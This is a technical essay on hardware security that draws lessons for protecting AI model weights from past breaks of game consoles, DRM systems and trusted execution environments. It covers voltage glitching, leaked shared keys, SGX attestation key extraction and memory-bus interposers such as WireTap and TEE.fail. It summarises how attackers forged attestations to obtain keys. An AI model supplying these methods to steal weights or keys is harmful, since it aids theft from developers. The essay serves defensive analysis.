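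If the leaked keys are genuine, people can use them to decrypt and study the console's startup software, but not to run their own software. Tom's Hardware expected the keys to help with later attacks and noted that Sony could replace them only in consoles it had not yet made. By October 2026, according to TweakTown's *A jailbroken PS5 can now run original Xbox games* (2026), owners were playing original Xbox games on jailbroken PlayStation 5s, though the leaked keys may have had nothing to do with it.

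More than twenty years after Huang's paper, Sony apparently still relied on a secret that many consoles shared. Avoiding shared secrets entirely would be hard, because every PlayStation 5 has to decrypt the same system software. A leaked decryption key would do more damage if it protected model weights, because someone who also had the encrypted file would need nothing more to get the weights, while a pirate with the key to a console's startup software still has a lot of work to do.

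### Making a chip skip its own checks

Some attacks don't need an error in the code. In *Glitching a $20k Piece of History*, Lu (2019) describes a glitch attack as exploiting how transistors respond to extreme changes in their operating conditions. The chip makes a mistake, such as skipping an instruction. If that instruction would have rejected unapproved software, the chip carries on as though the software had passed. Lu had earlier used sudden voltage changes to copy the boot code from a retail PlayStation Vita, Sony's handheld console.

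On the Xbox 360, owners could play copied games long before anyone did this. Less than six months after launch, a hacker had altered the software in the console's disc drive so that it reported copied discs as originals. *Microsoft respond to Xbox 360 firmware hack* (Williamson, 2006) quotes Microsoft as saying that "the core security system has not been broken" and that the attack involved only the exchange between the drive and the console. Microsoft was right, but copied games still ran, so the intact core security probably did little to help anyone who sold games.

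The best-known attack on the core system appeared in 2011. Hackers found that a brief pulse on the processor's reset line, at the moment the console checked its startup software, could make the check succeed when it should have failed. Owners could have a small circuit board fitted to produce the pulse at every startup. In October 2026 a developer called Grimdoomer released a new method that needs no added hardware. It uses the slow response of the console's mechanical hard drive to get past the hypervisor, the program that supervises all the others, according to *How the Peer Pressure softmod broke the Xbox 360 after 20 years* (Rob, 2026).

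Engineers often cite such add-on boards, known as modchips, when they propose sensors that detect tampering with a circuit board. Harrison, Jessurun and Tehranipoor (2024) object in *SoK* that the real causes of these breaks were implementation errors and weak security architecture, which researchers on tamper detection rarely discuss. The Switch supports their argument, because a sensor that detected new wires on the board would not have detected a USB cable. Tamper-proof accelerators like those in the flexHEG memo would need correct boot code as well as good sensors.

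### How Microsoft designed the Xbox One

Weston's slides repeat an old Microsoft rule that a computer is no longer yours once an attacker has unrestricted physical access to it, and add that Microsoft wanted to do better. Its most serious attempt was the Xbox One, which went on sale on 22 November 2013.

In *Guarding Against Physical Attacks*, a talk for Microsoft, Chen (2019) explained that the console trusts nothing it reads from its flash memory, hard drive or main memory. 3mdeb's *Platform Security Summit 2019 impressions. Part 1* (2019), an attendee's summary of another talk Chen gave that year, adds that Microsoft assumed attackers would watch and manipulate every pin of the processor. Microsoft considered only the inside of the chip safe, because its circuits were too small to modify at a reasonable price. The processor decrypts a game internally and encrypts it again with a different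 key before storing it in main memory. An attacker who tapped that memory, as Huang had tapped the original Xbox, would see only ciphertext.

Microsoft also expected attackers to find some flaws, and tried to limit what they could gain from each one. A separate security processor checks the software at every stage of startup. It makes keys available only at the stage that needs them, so a flaw in the operating system doesn't expose the keys used to start the console. Fuses prevent an owner from going back to an old version with a known flaw. RE//verse's *Hacking the Xbox One* (2026), the announcement of a conference talk, says the keys also change between versions, so an attacker who breaks one version can't decrypt the next. These measures suit a stream of new games and updates better than a model, because a thief needs to take the model only once.

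The boot ROM was the exception to this layered design. Everything else depended on it, and Microsoft couldn't replace it after manufacture, so the company kept it small, at about 19 kilobytes of code according to Semiconductor Engineering's *Breaking The “Unhackable” Xbox One*, and had it check two different signatures. Random delays made it harder to time a glitch, and the console had no working debug interface that would let an attacker watch the code run.

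According to 3mdeb, Microsoft aimed to make an attack cost an owner more than ten games, or about $600, rather than to make it impossible. This made commercial sense because console makers sell the hardware below cost and earn the money back on games. An owner will probably buy games if a hack costs more than copying them would save.

3mdeb also reports that Chen described a group that bought several consoles, stripped the chip layer by layer and worked out where to drill to disable its protections. 3mdeb calls this a successful break, but according to the abstract of Chen's other talk, nobody had cracked the console to enable piracy or cheating. Both could be true if the method required a laboratory and had to be repeated for every chip. Such an attack would cost far more than $600 and would not threaten game sales. But if the chip held the key to a model's weights, the attack would be a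 disaster for the model's owner, because even a million-dollar laboratory job is cheap compared with training a leading model.

### The break of 2026

In March 2026 the security researcher Markus Gaasedelen presented Bliss, his attack on the Xbox One's boot ROM, at RE//verse, a reverse-engineering conference. He briefly disturbed the voltage twice during startup. The first disturbance made the security processor skip the step that turns on its memory protection. The second, a little later, made it run data that Gaasedelen had supplied as if it were part of the boot code.

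Semiconductor Engineering puts the chance of success at about 1 percent for each glitch, so both succeed together about once in 10,000 attempts. Suppose, for illustration, that each attempt takes one second. Success would then take just under three hours on average. If Microsoft had added another check that needed a third glitch with the same odds, the average would have been nearly twelve days. Such defenses can make an attack much slower, but they can't prevent it as long as the owner can keep restarting the console.

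These odds apply only once the attacker knows exactly when to disturb the voltage. Finding that moment took Gaasedelen far more work. He had no debug interface, so he had to infer what the chip was doing from signs such as its power consumption and test different timings, which could take millions of restarts.

There is little reason to doubt that the attack works, although the public evidence comes mainly from Gaasedelen. TechSpot called it the first public, reproducible breach of the console's hardware defenses. Windows Central's *The original Xbox One has reportedly been jailbroken* hedges in its title but describes the attack as a success. Both accounts rely on Gaasedelen's talk rather than on a second team's results or confirmation from Microsoft.

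According to KitGuru and Kotaku, the attack works only on the original 2013 model, not on later versions such as the Xbox One S. Weston's slides say the Xbox One X has protection against glitches, which may be part of the reason. But the original boot ROM also had such protection, and twelve years passed before anyone showed publicly that it wasn't enough.

On the original model, Gaasedelen's code takes over before the security processor derives its keys or checks any signature, so he can decrypt every stage of the firmware and run whatever he likes. Schneier (2026), in *Microsoft Xbox One Hacked*, quotes a report that the attack also allows games to be decrypted. 3mdeb's summary mentions a global key, connected with game decryption, that only the boot ROM stage could use. It is not certain that the summary is accurate or that later models use the same key, but if both are true, one broken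 console from 2013 could expose a secret that protects newer ones.

### Reasons it lasted twelve years

The Xbox One's design explains much of its resistance to attack, since attackers broke Microsoft's two earlier consoles sooner and by simpler means. But fewer people may have tried to break it. Kotaku notes that the PlayStation 4 outsold the Xbox One by two to one. Windows Central adds that Microsoft offered a Developer Mode, which let owners run some of their own programs, including emulators for older consoles. Steil pointed out that the original Xbox used a single security system to block Linux, hobbyists' programs and copied games, which gave people with no interest in piracy a reason to attack it. With Developer Mode available, most of them had less reason to attack the Xbox One.

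Claims that a console is unbroken also need care. Chen said in 2019 that the PlayStation 4 had lasted nearly six years without a crack that enabled piracy or cheating, but Kotaku dates the console's jailbreak to 2016.

Twelve years may also be a poor forecast for chips sold today, because attackers have better tools. In October 2026, *Nintendo Switch 2 jailbreak breakthrough shows what AI can do* (Mirchandani, 2026) reported that somebody had jailbroken Nintendo's newest console with help from Codex, OpenAI's programming assistant, although limitations remained. *In the Age of Jailbroken Consoles* (Barr, 2026) describes inexperienced hackers using AI tools to get around console restrictions more generally. These are early press reports, and software that helps find errors in code may be less useful for attaching wires to a circuit board. Still, a shortage of skilled people helped protect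 older consoles, and it may not protect accelerators for as long.

### Practicing on a purchased accelerator

An accelerator also has a boot ROM, and its manufacturer needs ways to test the chip and to recover it if it fails to start. Such features have helped attackers before. The Switch's flaw was in its recovery mode, and Huang found that the original Xbox had test points for every pin of its rewritable memory chip, which the factory needed.

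An attacker can look for flaws in any accelerator of the same type as the one holding valuable weights. He can buy one new or second-hand, or divert one from a shipment. Schneier and Shostack observed in 1999 that attackers were remarkably good at getting hardware sent to them, often for free.

In *Opening pAMDora's box and unleashing a thousand paths*, tihmstar describes a project where such practice worked well. The researcher planned to build a modchip to play custom songs in a virtual-reality game on a console. Chips of the same type, with defective graphics circuits, are sold on cheap desktop circuit boards, so tihmstar bought some of these to experiment on, including broken ones. While first attempting fault injection, tihmstar found software bugs that proved more useful than the glitches. By exploiting one after another, tihmstar gained the highest level of control over the AMD security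 processor, the most protected part of the chip, and reported at least six bugs that AMD can't patch.

The two devices contained the same chip, but some of the findings didn't work on the console, and tihmstar had not yet managed to play the songs there. Attackers could have a similar problem with accelerators. A purchased chip may have different firmware or settings from one in a developer's data center, and the attacker might not learn this until he tried his method on the real target.

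### When the chip stays behind a guarded door

If a developer releases the key to its AI weights only to accelerators in its own guarded buildings, how much an attacker gains from studying the same model of accelerator at home depends on what he found.

| What he found on the purchased chip | What he would still need |
|---|---|
| A decryption secret shared by every chip | A copy of any file or key encrypted under it |
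| That chip's own attestation key | A key server that accepts any genuine chip |
| A software error in the boot ROM | A way to send data to a guarded chip during startup |
| A fault injection method | Physical access to a guarded chip, perhaps for hours |

The worst thing for an attacker to discover would be a secret shared across devices, because he could then do most of the damage without going near the building. Someone found such a secret cheaply in the original Xbox.

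The purchased chip's own key is harmless only if the key server checks more than whether the chip is genuine. Ordinary attestation shows that a manufacturer made the chip, which is also true of the attacker's. But a developer can give the server a list of the accelerators it has installed, and the server would then refuse the purchased chip, no matter how thoroughly the attacker had taken it apart.

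A boot ROM error is harder to deal with because the guarded chips have it too. The Switch's owner had to connect a cable, but an accelerator is permanently connected to a host computer. If the boot ROM accepts data from that computer before checking it, an intruder who takes over the host remotely could exploit the error, and physical security would not stop them. Developers can reduce the risk by ensuring that nothing outside the chip can put it into recovery mode unless someone is physically present.

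Physical security hinders fault injection more than it hinders the other attacks. The attacker can do the long search for the right timing at home, but he must still attach equipment to a guarded accelerator and restart it many times. At Gaasedelen's success rate, a 95 percent chance of success takes about 30,000 attempts, or more than eight hours at one per second. A developer can take an accelerator out of service and inspect it after ten failed starts, whereas a console maker could hardly disable a customer's console after a few, because a faulty power supply might have caused them.

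A thief who stole the accelerator and attacked it in a laboratory would often fail too. If the chip doesn't store the weights key, he gets only the hardware. He could break its boot ROM and then request the key from the server, but the server can refuse any accelerator that has disappeared from its rack. This protection is lost if the accelerator keeps the key in permanent storage, perhaps so that a customer can run the model offline. The developer is then in much the same position as a console maker.

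An attacker could also tamper with an accelerator at a supplier or in transit to the data center. The developer would then install the altered chip, add it to the server's list of approved accelerators and send it the weights key. A glitching circuit of the kind used on the Xbox 360 has to stay attached to the board, so a careful inspection might find it. An attacker who copied the chip's attestation key and then restored the hardware would leave less to find. To get the full benefit of its guards, the developer would have to protect each accelerator from the factory onward and, if the design allows it, replace the chip's keys on arrival.

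## Attacks on the trusted hardware that would hold weights

Plans for hardware-locked weights rely on TEEs to keep keys away from whoever operates the machine. Film studios have already tried this on their customers' PCs. After hobbyists took AACS keys from ordinary software players, the licensing authority introduced AACS2 for 4K Ultra HD Blu-ray discs and kept its specification secret. The CCC conference talk *Full AACSess* explains that playing the discs on a PC required CyberLink's program PowerDVD, Windows 10 and an Intel processor from the 7th to the 10th generation. These processors had Software Guard Extensions (SGX), a TEE that runs part of a program in a protected area called an enclave. Even the operating system can't read an enclave's memory, so a PC's owner could no longer find the keys by pausing the machine and searching its memory.

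### How researchers obtained the Ultra HD Blu-ray keys

PowerDVD comes without AACS2 keys. When it needs them, one of its enclaves proves to CyberLink's server by remote attestation that it is genuine, and the server sends the keys. The proposed systems for AI weights would release their keys in much the same way.

Van Schaik, Seto and colleagues (2022) reported in *SGX.Fail* that they had obtained the keys from this server. They used Foreshadow, an attack published in 2018, to extract the attestation key from an Intel processor that lacked recent security updates. They then ran CyberLink's key-downloading code as an ordinary program, outside SGX, while a Python script used the attestation key to sign a false statement that the code was inside an enclave. The server could not detect that the statement was false and sent them production device keys.

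With these keys, van Schaik and colleagues played an unmodified disc in VLC, a free video player, on a Linux computer without SGX support. The server's reply also contained the key to PowerDVD's encrypted AACS2 code, so they could read the secret specification and publish a description of it. CyberLink had left a nearly identical copy of that code unprotected in another file, apparently by mistake. Van Schaik and colleagues thought AACS2 was well designed but failed because it relied on SGX.

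### Why updates had not protected the machines

Intel had fixed Foreshadow years earlier. Intel corrects flaws in SGX by issuing new microcode, the low-level instructions that control a processor, and attestation shows whether a machine has installed the update. CyberLink could therefore see that the researchers' processor was out of date, but its server accepted out-of-date machines.

CyberLink would have lost many of its customers if it had refused them. The new microcode reaches a PC in an update to its BIOS, the firmware that starts the machine. The PC's manufacturer has to test and publish this update, and the owner usually has to install it by hand. Van Schaik and colleagues examined BIOS updates from six manufacturers for six serious SGX flaws. The median delay after a flaw became public ranged from 25 days at HP to 125 days at Lenovo, and the typical manufacturer took 52 days. Many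 owners probably never installed the updates. CyberLink made the same choice as the streaming services that accepted PlayReady's software version, for the same reason.

An AI developer can be stricter because professionals maintain its servers and can install an update within days. But the developer depends on the chip manufacturer to stop vouching for machines with a known flaw, which Intel has been slow to do. Van Schaik and colleagues showed the consequences with the Secret Network, a blockchain that keeps transactions private by processing them inside SGX enclaves. Every enclave holds the same master key, just as every accelerator running a locked model would receive the same data key.

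Unlike CyberLink, the Secret Network tried to reject vulnerable machines. In August 2022, other researchers published a flaw that exposed data inside enclaves, but Intel's attestation service kept reporting unpatched machines as trusted. Intel planned to continue until March 2023 to give manufacturers time to distribute the fix. Van Schaik and colleagues bought a server with the flaw, joined the network and extracted the master key that their enclave received. They could then decrypt every private transaction since the blockchain began. After they reported this, Intel moved its deadline up to November for some machines and January for others.

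The SGX.Fail project's website, *How Stuff Gets eXposed*, divides the attack into two stages. In the first, the attacker gets the Secret Network to put its master key on a vulnerable machine, which required only the right PC and the ordinary installation instructions. The second stage is extracting the key, which takes expertise but no further contact with the network. The network stopped accepting new machines on 4 October 2022, eight weeks after the flaw became public. Anyone who joined before then still had an encrypted copy of the key on disk and could extract it years later. The network's developers estimated that about 4 percent of the machines already registered might be vulnerable.

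A model owner could lose its weights key in the same way if the TEE saved an encrypted copy on disk to speed up restarts. Fetching the key from the server at each restart would be safer, as would having the server stop releasing it as soon as anyone announces a serious flaw. Withholding the key could interrupt the model's service for days, so the owner would need to decide in advance which flaws justify that.

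Intel dropped SGX from its consumer processors before van Schaik and colleagues published their work, so the work did not cause the removal. Intel tells customers that Core processors from the 11th generation onward lack SGX and therefore can't play Ultra HD Blu-ray discs. PowerDVD's remaining customers had older processors, which kept accumulating known flaws. Van Schaik and colleagues suggested that CyberLink divide these customers into small groups, each with its own AACS key, so it could trace a leak and revoke only that group's key. Intel kept SGX in its Xeon server processors, which are more like the machines that would handle model weights.

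### What an attacker can do with an attestation key

An Intel enclave signs each SGX attestation, but the signature shows only that somebody used the machine's attestation key. The attestation accurately identifies the running program as long as the key stays inside a processor that measures programs correctly. An attacker who has copied the key can sign the approved program's hash while running a different program. The hash is easy to obtain because the server has to accept it from every genuine machine.

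An attacker can extract the attestation key from a machine that has never held the weights, then use a second machine to request them. The second machine needs neither a TEE nor an Intel processor. Van Schaik and colleagues built an emulator that runs SGX programs on AMD, ARM and Apple processors and passes attestation with an extracted key. If an AI key server accepted an attestation signed with that key, it would encrypt the weights key for the attacker's program, which could decrypt it in ordinary memory.

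As with the stolen PlayReady identities, the attacker can keep requesting keys until the model's owner revokes the attestation key. The original SGX system made revocation harder because Intel had designed it to protect customers' privacy. A server could verify that a genuine Intel processor had signed a statement, but not which one. Each revoked processor also slowed attestation for the rest of its group. Van Schaik and colleagues estimated that an attacker with $36 million could compromise about 720,000 machines in one group and publish their keys, after which a single attestation would take about an hour. A model's owner doesn't need this anonymity and is better off with a system that identifies each processor.

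### The memory-bus attacks of 2025

Intel could fix Foreshadow with an update. In the autumn of 2025, researchers announced three attacks that updates couldn't fix, because the attacks exploited how server processors encrypt their memory. All three use an interposer, a small circuit board that sits between a memory module and its slot and can observe or redirect the traffic. Huang did something similar to the original Xbox in 2002, but the Xbox sent its secrets unencrypted.

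A server processor with a TEE encrypts protected data before sending it to memory, but the encryption is deterministic, so the same data at the same address always produces the same ciphertext. Suppose a memory location contains either 0 or 1, and the processor encrypts 0 as 58 and 1 as 23. An observer who sees 58 can't decrypt it, but if he has seen 58 there when he knew the value was 0, he can recognize every later 0 at that address. With enough of these matches, he can read secrets without learning the encryption key.

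Keysight (2025), a maker of electronic test equipment, explains that chip manufacturers accepted this weakness because encryption has to keep up with hundreds of gigabytes of memory traffic per second. The manufacturers also left out a check that would detect old data being sent back in place of new data.

Two of the attacks targeted servers with DDR4 memory, and the third targeted those with the newer DDR5. Intel's TDX and AMD's SEV-SNP, in the table, are TEEs that protect an entire virtual machine, whereas SGX protects part of a program.

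| Attack | TEEs affected | Cost of the interposer setup | What the researchers achieved |
|---|---|---|---|
| Battering RAM | Intel SGX and AMD SEV-SNP, with DDR4 | About $50 | Reading and changing SGX memory, and falsifying SEV-SNP attestation |
| WireTap | Intel SGX, with DDR4 | Under $1,000 | Extracting an SGX attestation key |
| TEE.fail | Intel SGX and TDX and AMD SEV-SNP, with DDR5 | Under $1,000 | Forging SGX and TDX attestations, and extracting signing keys from an AMD virtual machine |

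Researchers at KU Leuven and the University of Birmingham developed Battering RAM. Its interposer behaves normally while the server starts, so it passes the processor's checks. The attacker then flips a switch, and the interposer redirects protected addresses to memory the attacker controls (The Hacker News, 2025). KU Leuven said the attack needed only limited physical access to the motherboard.

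Researchers at Georgia Tech and Purdue University used WireTap's interposer, which only observes traffic, to extract the key that signs SGX attestations. *Physical integrity, attestation, and the state of permissionless TEEs*, a post on an Ethereum research forum, puts the time needed at under 45 minutes. The researchers then joined the Secret Network's test network with a forged attestation, and it sent them its master key. This came three years after van Schaik and colleagues' attack on the same project.

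A team from the same two universities extended the method to current servers with TEE.fail. *Poster* (Chuang, Seto and colleagues, 2026), a summary of this work, describes tests on Intel's 5th-generation Xeon and AMD's Zen 5 processors. In *TEE.fail* (2025), Intel also lists its 4th-generation Xeon and Xeon 6 processors as affected. An earlier memory-bus attack, presented in *An Off-Chip Attack on Hardware Enclaves via the Memory Bus* (Lee, Jung and colleagues, 2020), had led people to think that the equipment for such attacks cost about $170,000. Chuang and colleagues built their equipment from second-hand parts, with tweezers and simple soldering irons.

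The TEE.fail attacker also has to control the server's operating system, which the person who runs the server already does. An article quoted in Schneier on Security's *New Attacks Against Secure Enclaves* (2025) says the attack takes three minutes. That presumably excludes the time needed to build the equipment and learn to use it.

An attacker can calculate the Intel key from a single signature. As on the PlayStation 3, the weak point is the secret random number used to make each ECDSA signature. Intel's software, unlike Sony's, uses a new number each time, but an attacker who can recognize encrypted values in memory can work out that number while the processor is signing.

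The Intel servers were fully updated and had trusted status when Chuang and colleagues extracted their keys, so a key server that required the latest updates would have accepted the forged attestations. Better protection for the attestation software would not have been enough either, because in a separate test the researchers took a Secret Network machine's private key from its enclave and used it to obtain the network's master key without forging an attestation. Someone with physical access to a server that handles a weights key could try the same approach.

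An attacker may not need a key to steal weights. Unmitigated Risk, a security blog, lists a 2024 attack called HyperTheft that extracted a model's weights by observing patterns in encrypted data. If that method worked on large models, encrypting the weights in a server's memory would not be enough to hide them from the server's operator. The blog's timeline also includes several software attacks on SEV-SNP and TDX between 2023 and 2024, so breaking these TEEs does not always require physical access.

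### A borrowed attestation from an NVIDIA GPU

TEE.fail also affected NVIDIA's confidential computing, although Chuang and colleagues did not extract a key from a GPU or read its memory. A server with a protected NVIDIA GPU provides two signed statements, one from the TEE on its main processor and another from the GPU. Chuang and colleagues forged the processor's statement with their Intel key and passed on a genuine GPU statement from a different computer. *New physical attacks are quickly diluting secure enclave defenses*, a news article, reports that the GPU's statement does not identify the virtual machine using the GPU, and that the problem affects the H100, H200, B100 and B200.

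The researchers tested this on two applications, a language-model interface and a tool for running code notebooks. Both applications relied on dstack, a toolkit from the blockchain project Phala Network. Both passed NVIDIA's attestation while running without any TEE protection. The Hacker News quotes the researchers as saying attackers could use extracted keys "to run AI workloads without any TEE protections."

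An AI developer's loss would depend on where its system decrypts the weights. If a TEE on the main processor decrypts them before sending them to the GPU, an attacker who can forge that TEE's statement can obtain them. Tying the GPU's statement to one virtual machine would not help much, because the attacker could connect a genuine GPU to his forged virtual machine and copy the weights as they passed through. If the GPU does the decryption, the key server can encrypt the weights key so that only that GPU can recover it. The attacker could still present the GPU's statement as his own, but he couldn't decrypt the server's reply.

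In NVIDIA's current design, the GPU's security depends partly on the host processor. *Confidential LLM Inference* (2025), a performance study, notes that a confidential GPU requires a TEE on the host processor, which encrypts the data it exchanges with the GPU. An attacker who targets the host may therefore never have to defeat the GPU's own defenses.

Those defenses have improved. The H100 leaves both its memory and its direct links to other GPUs unencrypted, so a model spread over several H100s has to send data through the host to keep it protected. *Confidential LLM Inference* says the B100 encrypts both. The test setup in *Benchmarking Confidential Computing Performance on NVIDIA Blackwell GPUs* (2026) also encrypts the links, and its GPUs release their session keys only after the whole chain of attestation is verified. But that study measured how much the protection reduces speed and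 did not test whether it could be broken.

An interposer like those used in 2025 would be hard to fit to one of these GPUs because the GPU's memory is in the same package as its processor, with no slot between them. The host server's memory is easier to reach, which may explain why the researchers got around NVIDIA's protection through Intel's processor.

NVIDIA's own system is difficult for outsiders to examine. For *NVIDIA GPU Confidential Computing Demystified* (2025), researchers from IBM and Ohio State University had to piece together its design from scattered documents. Only the GPU's kernel module was open source, and they could only speculate about some of the other components. They found weaknesses and reported them to NVIDIA's security team. A later version of the study, *Blueprint, Bootstrap, and Bridge*, tested whether data stayed protected on different routes between the processor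 and the GPU. Chuang and colleagues could check Intel's memory encryption with second-hand equipment, but an AI developer that relies on NVIDIA's system has to trust the company's description of much of it.

Rowhammer is an attack in which software reads the same rows of memory so often that bits change in neighboring rows. *GPUBreach* (2026) uses it to gain unauthorized privileges on a GPU. *GPUThor* (2026) extends it to GPUs with error-correcting memory, which normally repairs changed bits. Rowhammer matters for guarded data centers because an attacker can run it as a program, without physical access to the machine. To reach weights inside a confidential GPU, the attacker would also have to get past its encryption and access controls.

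### Physical attacks and the vendors' threat model

Intel and AMD did not dispute the results. Intel wrote that TEE.fail did not change its earlier statement that physical attacks of this type were out of scope. AMD said in *Compromising Trusted Execution Environments through DDR5 Memory Bus Interposition* (2025) that it plans no mitigation because SEV-SNP does not cover physical attacks.

This is a reasonable position for a company that rents servers from a large cloud provider. The company may trust the provider to secure the building without wanting to trust every administrator or every other customer's software on the same machine. A TEE still protects it from both. *TEE Anchor* (2026) points out that installing an interposer requires physical access to the machine.

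Manufacturers rely on the machine's owner to keep physical attackers out. This position makes less sense when the customer buys a TEE because it doesn't trust the owner, and Chuang and colleagues found that many applications use TEEs for this reason. One of their examples was BuilderNet, which assembles blocks of Ethereum transactions. They showed that a dishonest operator could read BuilderNet's secrets and profit from advance knowledge of transactions without anyone noticing.

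Suppose an AI developer installs its model on a bank's premises so that the bank's data never leaves the building. The developer wants the TEE to stop the bank from copying the weights. But the bank owns the server, controls its operating system and can open the case, and Intel and AMD have both said that their TEEs are not designed to withstand that kind of physical access. The developer would have to rely on its contract with the bank, or on the bank having no interest in stealing the model.

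If the developer runs the model in its own data center, the vendors' exclusion of physical attacks matters much less, though technicians and suppliers could still carry out such attacks. The Hacker News noted that an attacker could install WireTap's interposer through the supply chain, before the server reaches its owner.

The most serious problem is that an attacker can buy a server and extract its attestation key at home. If the developer's key server accepts any genuine, up-to-date Intel processor, the attacker can then use the extracted key to request the key that decrypts the weights, even if no intruder has ever entered the developer's data center.

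### Releasing keys only to known machines

Trusting only processors on a list of the developer's own would stop this attack, just as it would stop an attacker with a purchased accelerator. WireTap's researchers recommended that networks stop letting arbitrary machines join as trusted members. Chuang and colleagues proposed allowing only processors known to be in physically secure places, or at least verifying that a machine is in a secure cloud data center. They reported that several blockchain projects were already implementing both ideas. *TEE Anchor* proposes a way for an organization to endorse the machines it knows that works with different manufacturers' TEEs.

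These measures are easier for an AI developer, which knows its own servers, than for a blockchain. Projects such as the Secret Network want strangers to contribute machines, and a list of approved processors partly defeats that purpose. Such a list is the cheapest available remedy and needs no new hardware.

But a technician who extracted the attestation key from a listed server could use it to make another computer pose as that server. The developer could make this harder by accepting key requests only over its internal network, and by investigating whenever a server restarts without explanation, since fitting an interposer normally requires switching the server off. Verifying the server's location helps only if the people there are trustworthy. In the bank's case, it would only confirm that the server was held by the party the developer was worried about.

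### Memory encryption that hides repetition

A better memory encryption system would remove the flaw behind all three attacks, but it would need two additional features because the attacks work differently. Battering RAM feeds the processor the wrong data from memory. The processor could detect this with an authentication tag and a counter that shows whether the data is current, and Intel's TDX already has an optional integrity mode that detects simple versions of the attack. WireTap and TEE.fail only observe memory traffic, so the processor has nothing to detect. To defeat them, the processor would have to encrypt the same data differently each time.

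According to Chuang and colleagues, the version of SGX in Intel's older consumer processors had memory safeguards that the server version lacks, but it could protect at most 512 megabytes. Intel gave up these safeguards to raise the limit to a terabyte. Nobody has yet shown how to keep them at the larger size without an unacceptable loss of speed, and Chuang and colleagues call for more research on this. Intel told them that it could not change the encryption on existing processors with a microcode update, so any improvement would require new chips.

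A two-terabyte model is nearly 4,000 times too large for the old system, but the model's key would easily fit. A manufacturer could therefore give a server a small area of strongly protected memory for keys and the loader, and let the weights pass through ordinary memory still encrypted with the data key. The accelerator would decrypt them inside its own package. This would block the attacks of 2025 without slowing all the server's memory, provided the loader never put the key anywhere else. The design is hypothetical, and it wouldn't have protected the machines against a software flaw like Foreshadow.

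### Enclosures that respond to tampering

A third approach is to stop people from reaching the circuits. *Part II* (Petrie and Aarne, 2025), a technical report on the flexHEG accelerators, distinguishes two types of enclosure. A tamper-evident enclosure shows an inspector that somebody has opened it. A tamper-responding one detects the intrusion and disables the accelerator before the attacker can extract its secrets.

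Petrie and Aarne consider tamper evidence sufficient for verifying how a country or company has used its accelerators, because large-scale cheating would be noticed. Ansari (2026), in *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute*, also argues for tamper evidence and compares it with the nuclear inspections of the International Atomic Energy Agency. The argument is sound for treaties, where a violator needs many chips to gain an advantage and has to fear what happens if it is caught, but it doesn't work for secret weights. A developer that found a broken seal would know that somebody might have its model but couldn't get the model back, so the enclosure has to respond before the thief gets in.

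Banks already keep cryptographic keys in small commercial devices, called hardware security modules, that respond to tampering. An accelerator is harder to enclose because it produces far more heat and needs fast connections to other chips. Petrie and Aarne require the enclosure to work with both air and liquid cooling and to cause few false alarms. In April 2025 they listed even a tamper-evident enclosure as a future project. A year later, Ansari put on-chip metering, including the flexHEG design with its enclosure, in the research and development category, which is for mechanisms without working prototypes.

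Locking weights requires less drastic measures than enforcing a treaty. On detecting tampering, a flexHEG device has to disable itself permanently, or its owner could remove the controls and keep using the chip. A device that only guards weights can erase its keys and memory and leave the accelerator intact. Suppose, with invented figures, that a developer has 50,000 enclosed accelerators, each with a one-in-a-thousand chance of a false alarm per year. Disabling them permanently after false alarms would destroy about 50 a year. With erasure, the developer would inspect those 50 and reload their keys.

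An enclosure around the accelerator alone would leave the host processor's memory exposed, and the memory-bus attacks of 2025 targeted that memory. If the host handles readable weights or their key, its processor and memory have to be inside the enclosure too, and a technician could no longer replace a faulty memory module without triggering the response. If the accelerator handled the key and decrypted the weights itself, the enclosure could be smaller and repairs would be easier.

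Petrie and Aarne estimate that integrated flexHEG hardware would take 3.7 to 7.9 years to displace older accelerators in frontier AI development. Adding it to all the leading designs would take one to four of those years, and the older chips would become obsolete over the rest. A developer that wants to protect just its own model could start earlier, because it needs only enough enclosed accelerators to run that model. Fitting enclosures to existing accelerators could be quicker still, though Petrie and Aarne warn that an attacker may find it easier to separate added parts from the chip.

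## Getting the content without the key

Output capture means copying a film after the player has decrypted it. An enclosure that nobody could open would keep the player's key secret but wouldn't prevent this, because the player must still output the film. Use by proxy means getting an approved device to do its normal work for people who have no right to use it. In key theft, the attacker obtains a secret and no longer needs the device. Someone with an AACS processing key could open discs he had never played, whereas someone who records a screen has to play every film in full.

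### Why studios couldn't close the route

In June 2006 Chris Cookson, Warner Bros.' chief technology officer, asked the US Senate for help with what the film industry called the analog hole. *Testimony of Chris Cookson* (Cookson, 2006) distinguished it from circumvention with a program such as DeCSS. A customer who records from a DVD player's analog output is using legitimate equipment in the normal way, and the player can't detect whether it is connected to a television or a recorder. A PC capture card cost about $25, and one seller offered a $25 rebate.

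To get the keys for decrypting films, makers of players had to sign a license and follow its rules. Makers of analog recorders needed no key, so the studios could not impose rules on them this way. Cookson wanted Congress to require recorders to respond to two marks in the video signal, but acknowledged that these would not stop determined pirates. He opposed a ban on analog outputs because new players would not have worked with older televisions, and players already sold would have kept their outputs.

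Encrypting every connection wouldn't have solved the problem either. The studio has to show the film to the same person it wants to stop from copying it, and that person can record the screen with a camera.

### Copying a film with the Print Screen key

About two weeks after Cookson's testimony, the German magazine c't reported that pressing Print Screen during a high-definition film saved the current frame at full resolution. The Register's *Print Screen button enables HD DVD, Blu-ray Disc duplication* (2006) reported that this worked with HD DVD on a Toshiba laptop and with Blu-ray on a Sony PC. Both computers ran WinDVD, a licensed player.

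A two-hour film has 172,800 frames, too many to copy by hand, but c't calculated that an ordinary PC was fast enough to automate the process, according to Engadget's *Security hole found in early HD-DVD software* (2006). The pirate would have to record the sound separately and combine it with the frames. The uncompressed frames would take up about a terabyte, so he would also have to compress them again and lose some quality.

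Tom's Hardware's *"Print" key derails copy protection in first-gen HD software* reported that Toshiba confirmed the problem and planned to update the player and the graphics driver, but maintained that WinDVD had not broken the AACS rules. Later versions fixed the problem, and nobody is known to have released a film copied this way. Five months after the discovery, hobbyists began extracting title keys, which gave them the original compressed video, a better copy than they could get by capturing the output.

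### HDCP converters

A player that uses HDCP sends video only to a device with valid HDCP keys. That device may be a licensed repeater, such as a home-cinema receiver, which decrypts the video and encrypts it again for the screen. A "stripper" also decrypts the video but sends it on unencrypted.

In December 2015, Digital Content Protection, which licenses HDCP, and Warner Bros. sued LegendSky, the maker of HDFury devices. Their *Complaint for Damages and Injunctive Relief* (2015) alleged that the devices removed even HDCP 2.2, the version that protected 4K video. LegendSky replied that the devices only converted newer versions of HDCP to older ones, which the license allowed, and that Netflix and Disney had bought them. TorrentFreak's *Warner Bros and Intel Sued Over Defamatory 4K Piracy Claims* noted that several 4K films and series had leaked right after the devices went on sale. The timing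 suggests a connection, but it doesn't show how anyone made those copies.

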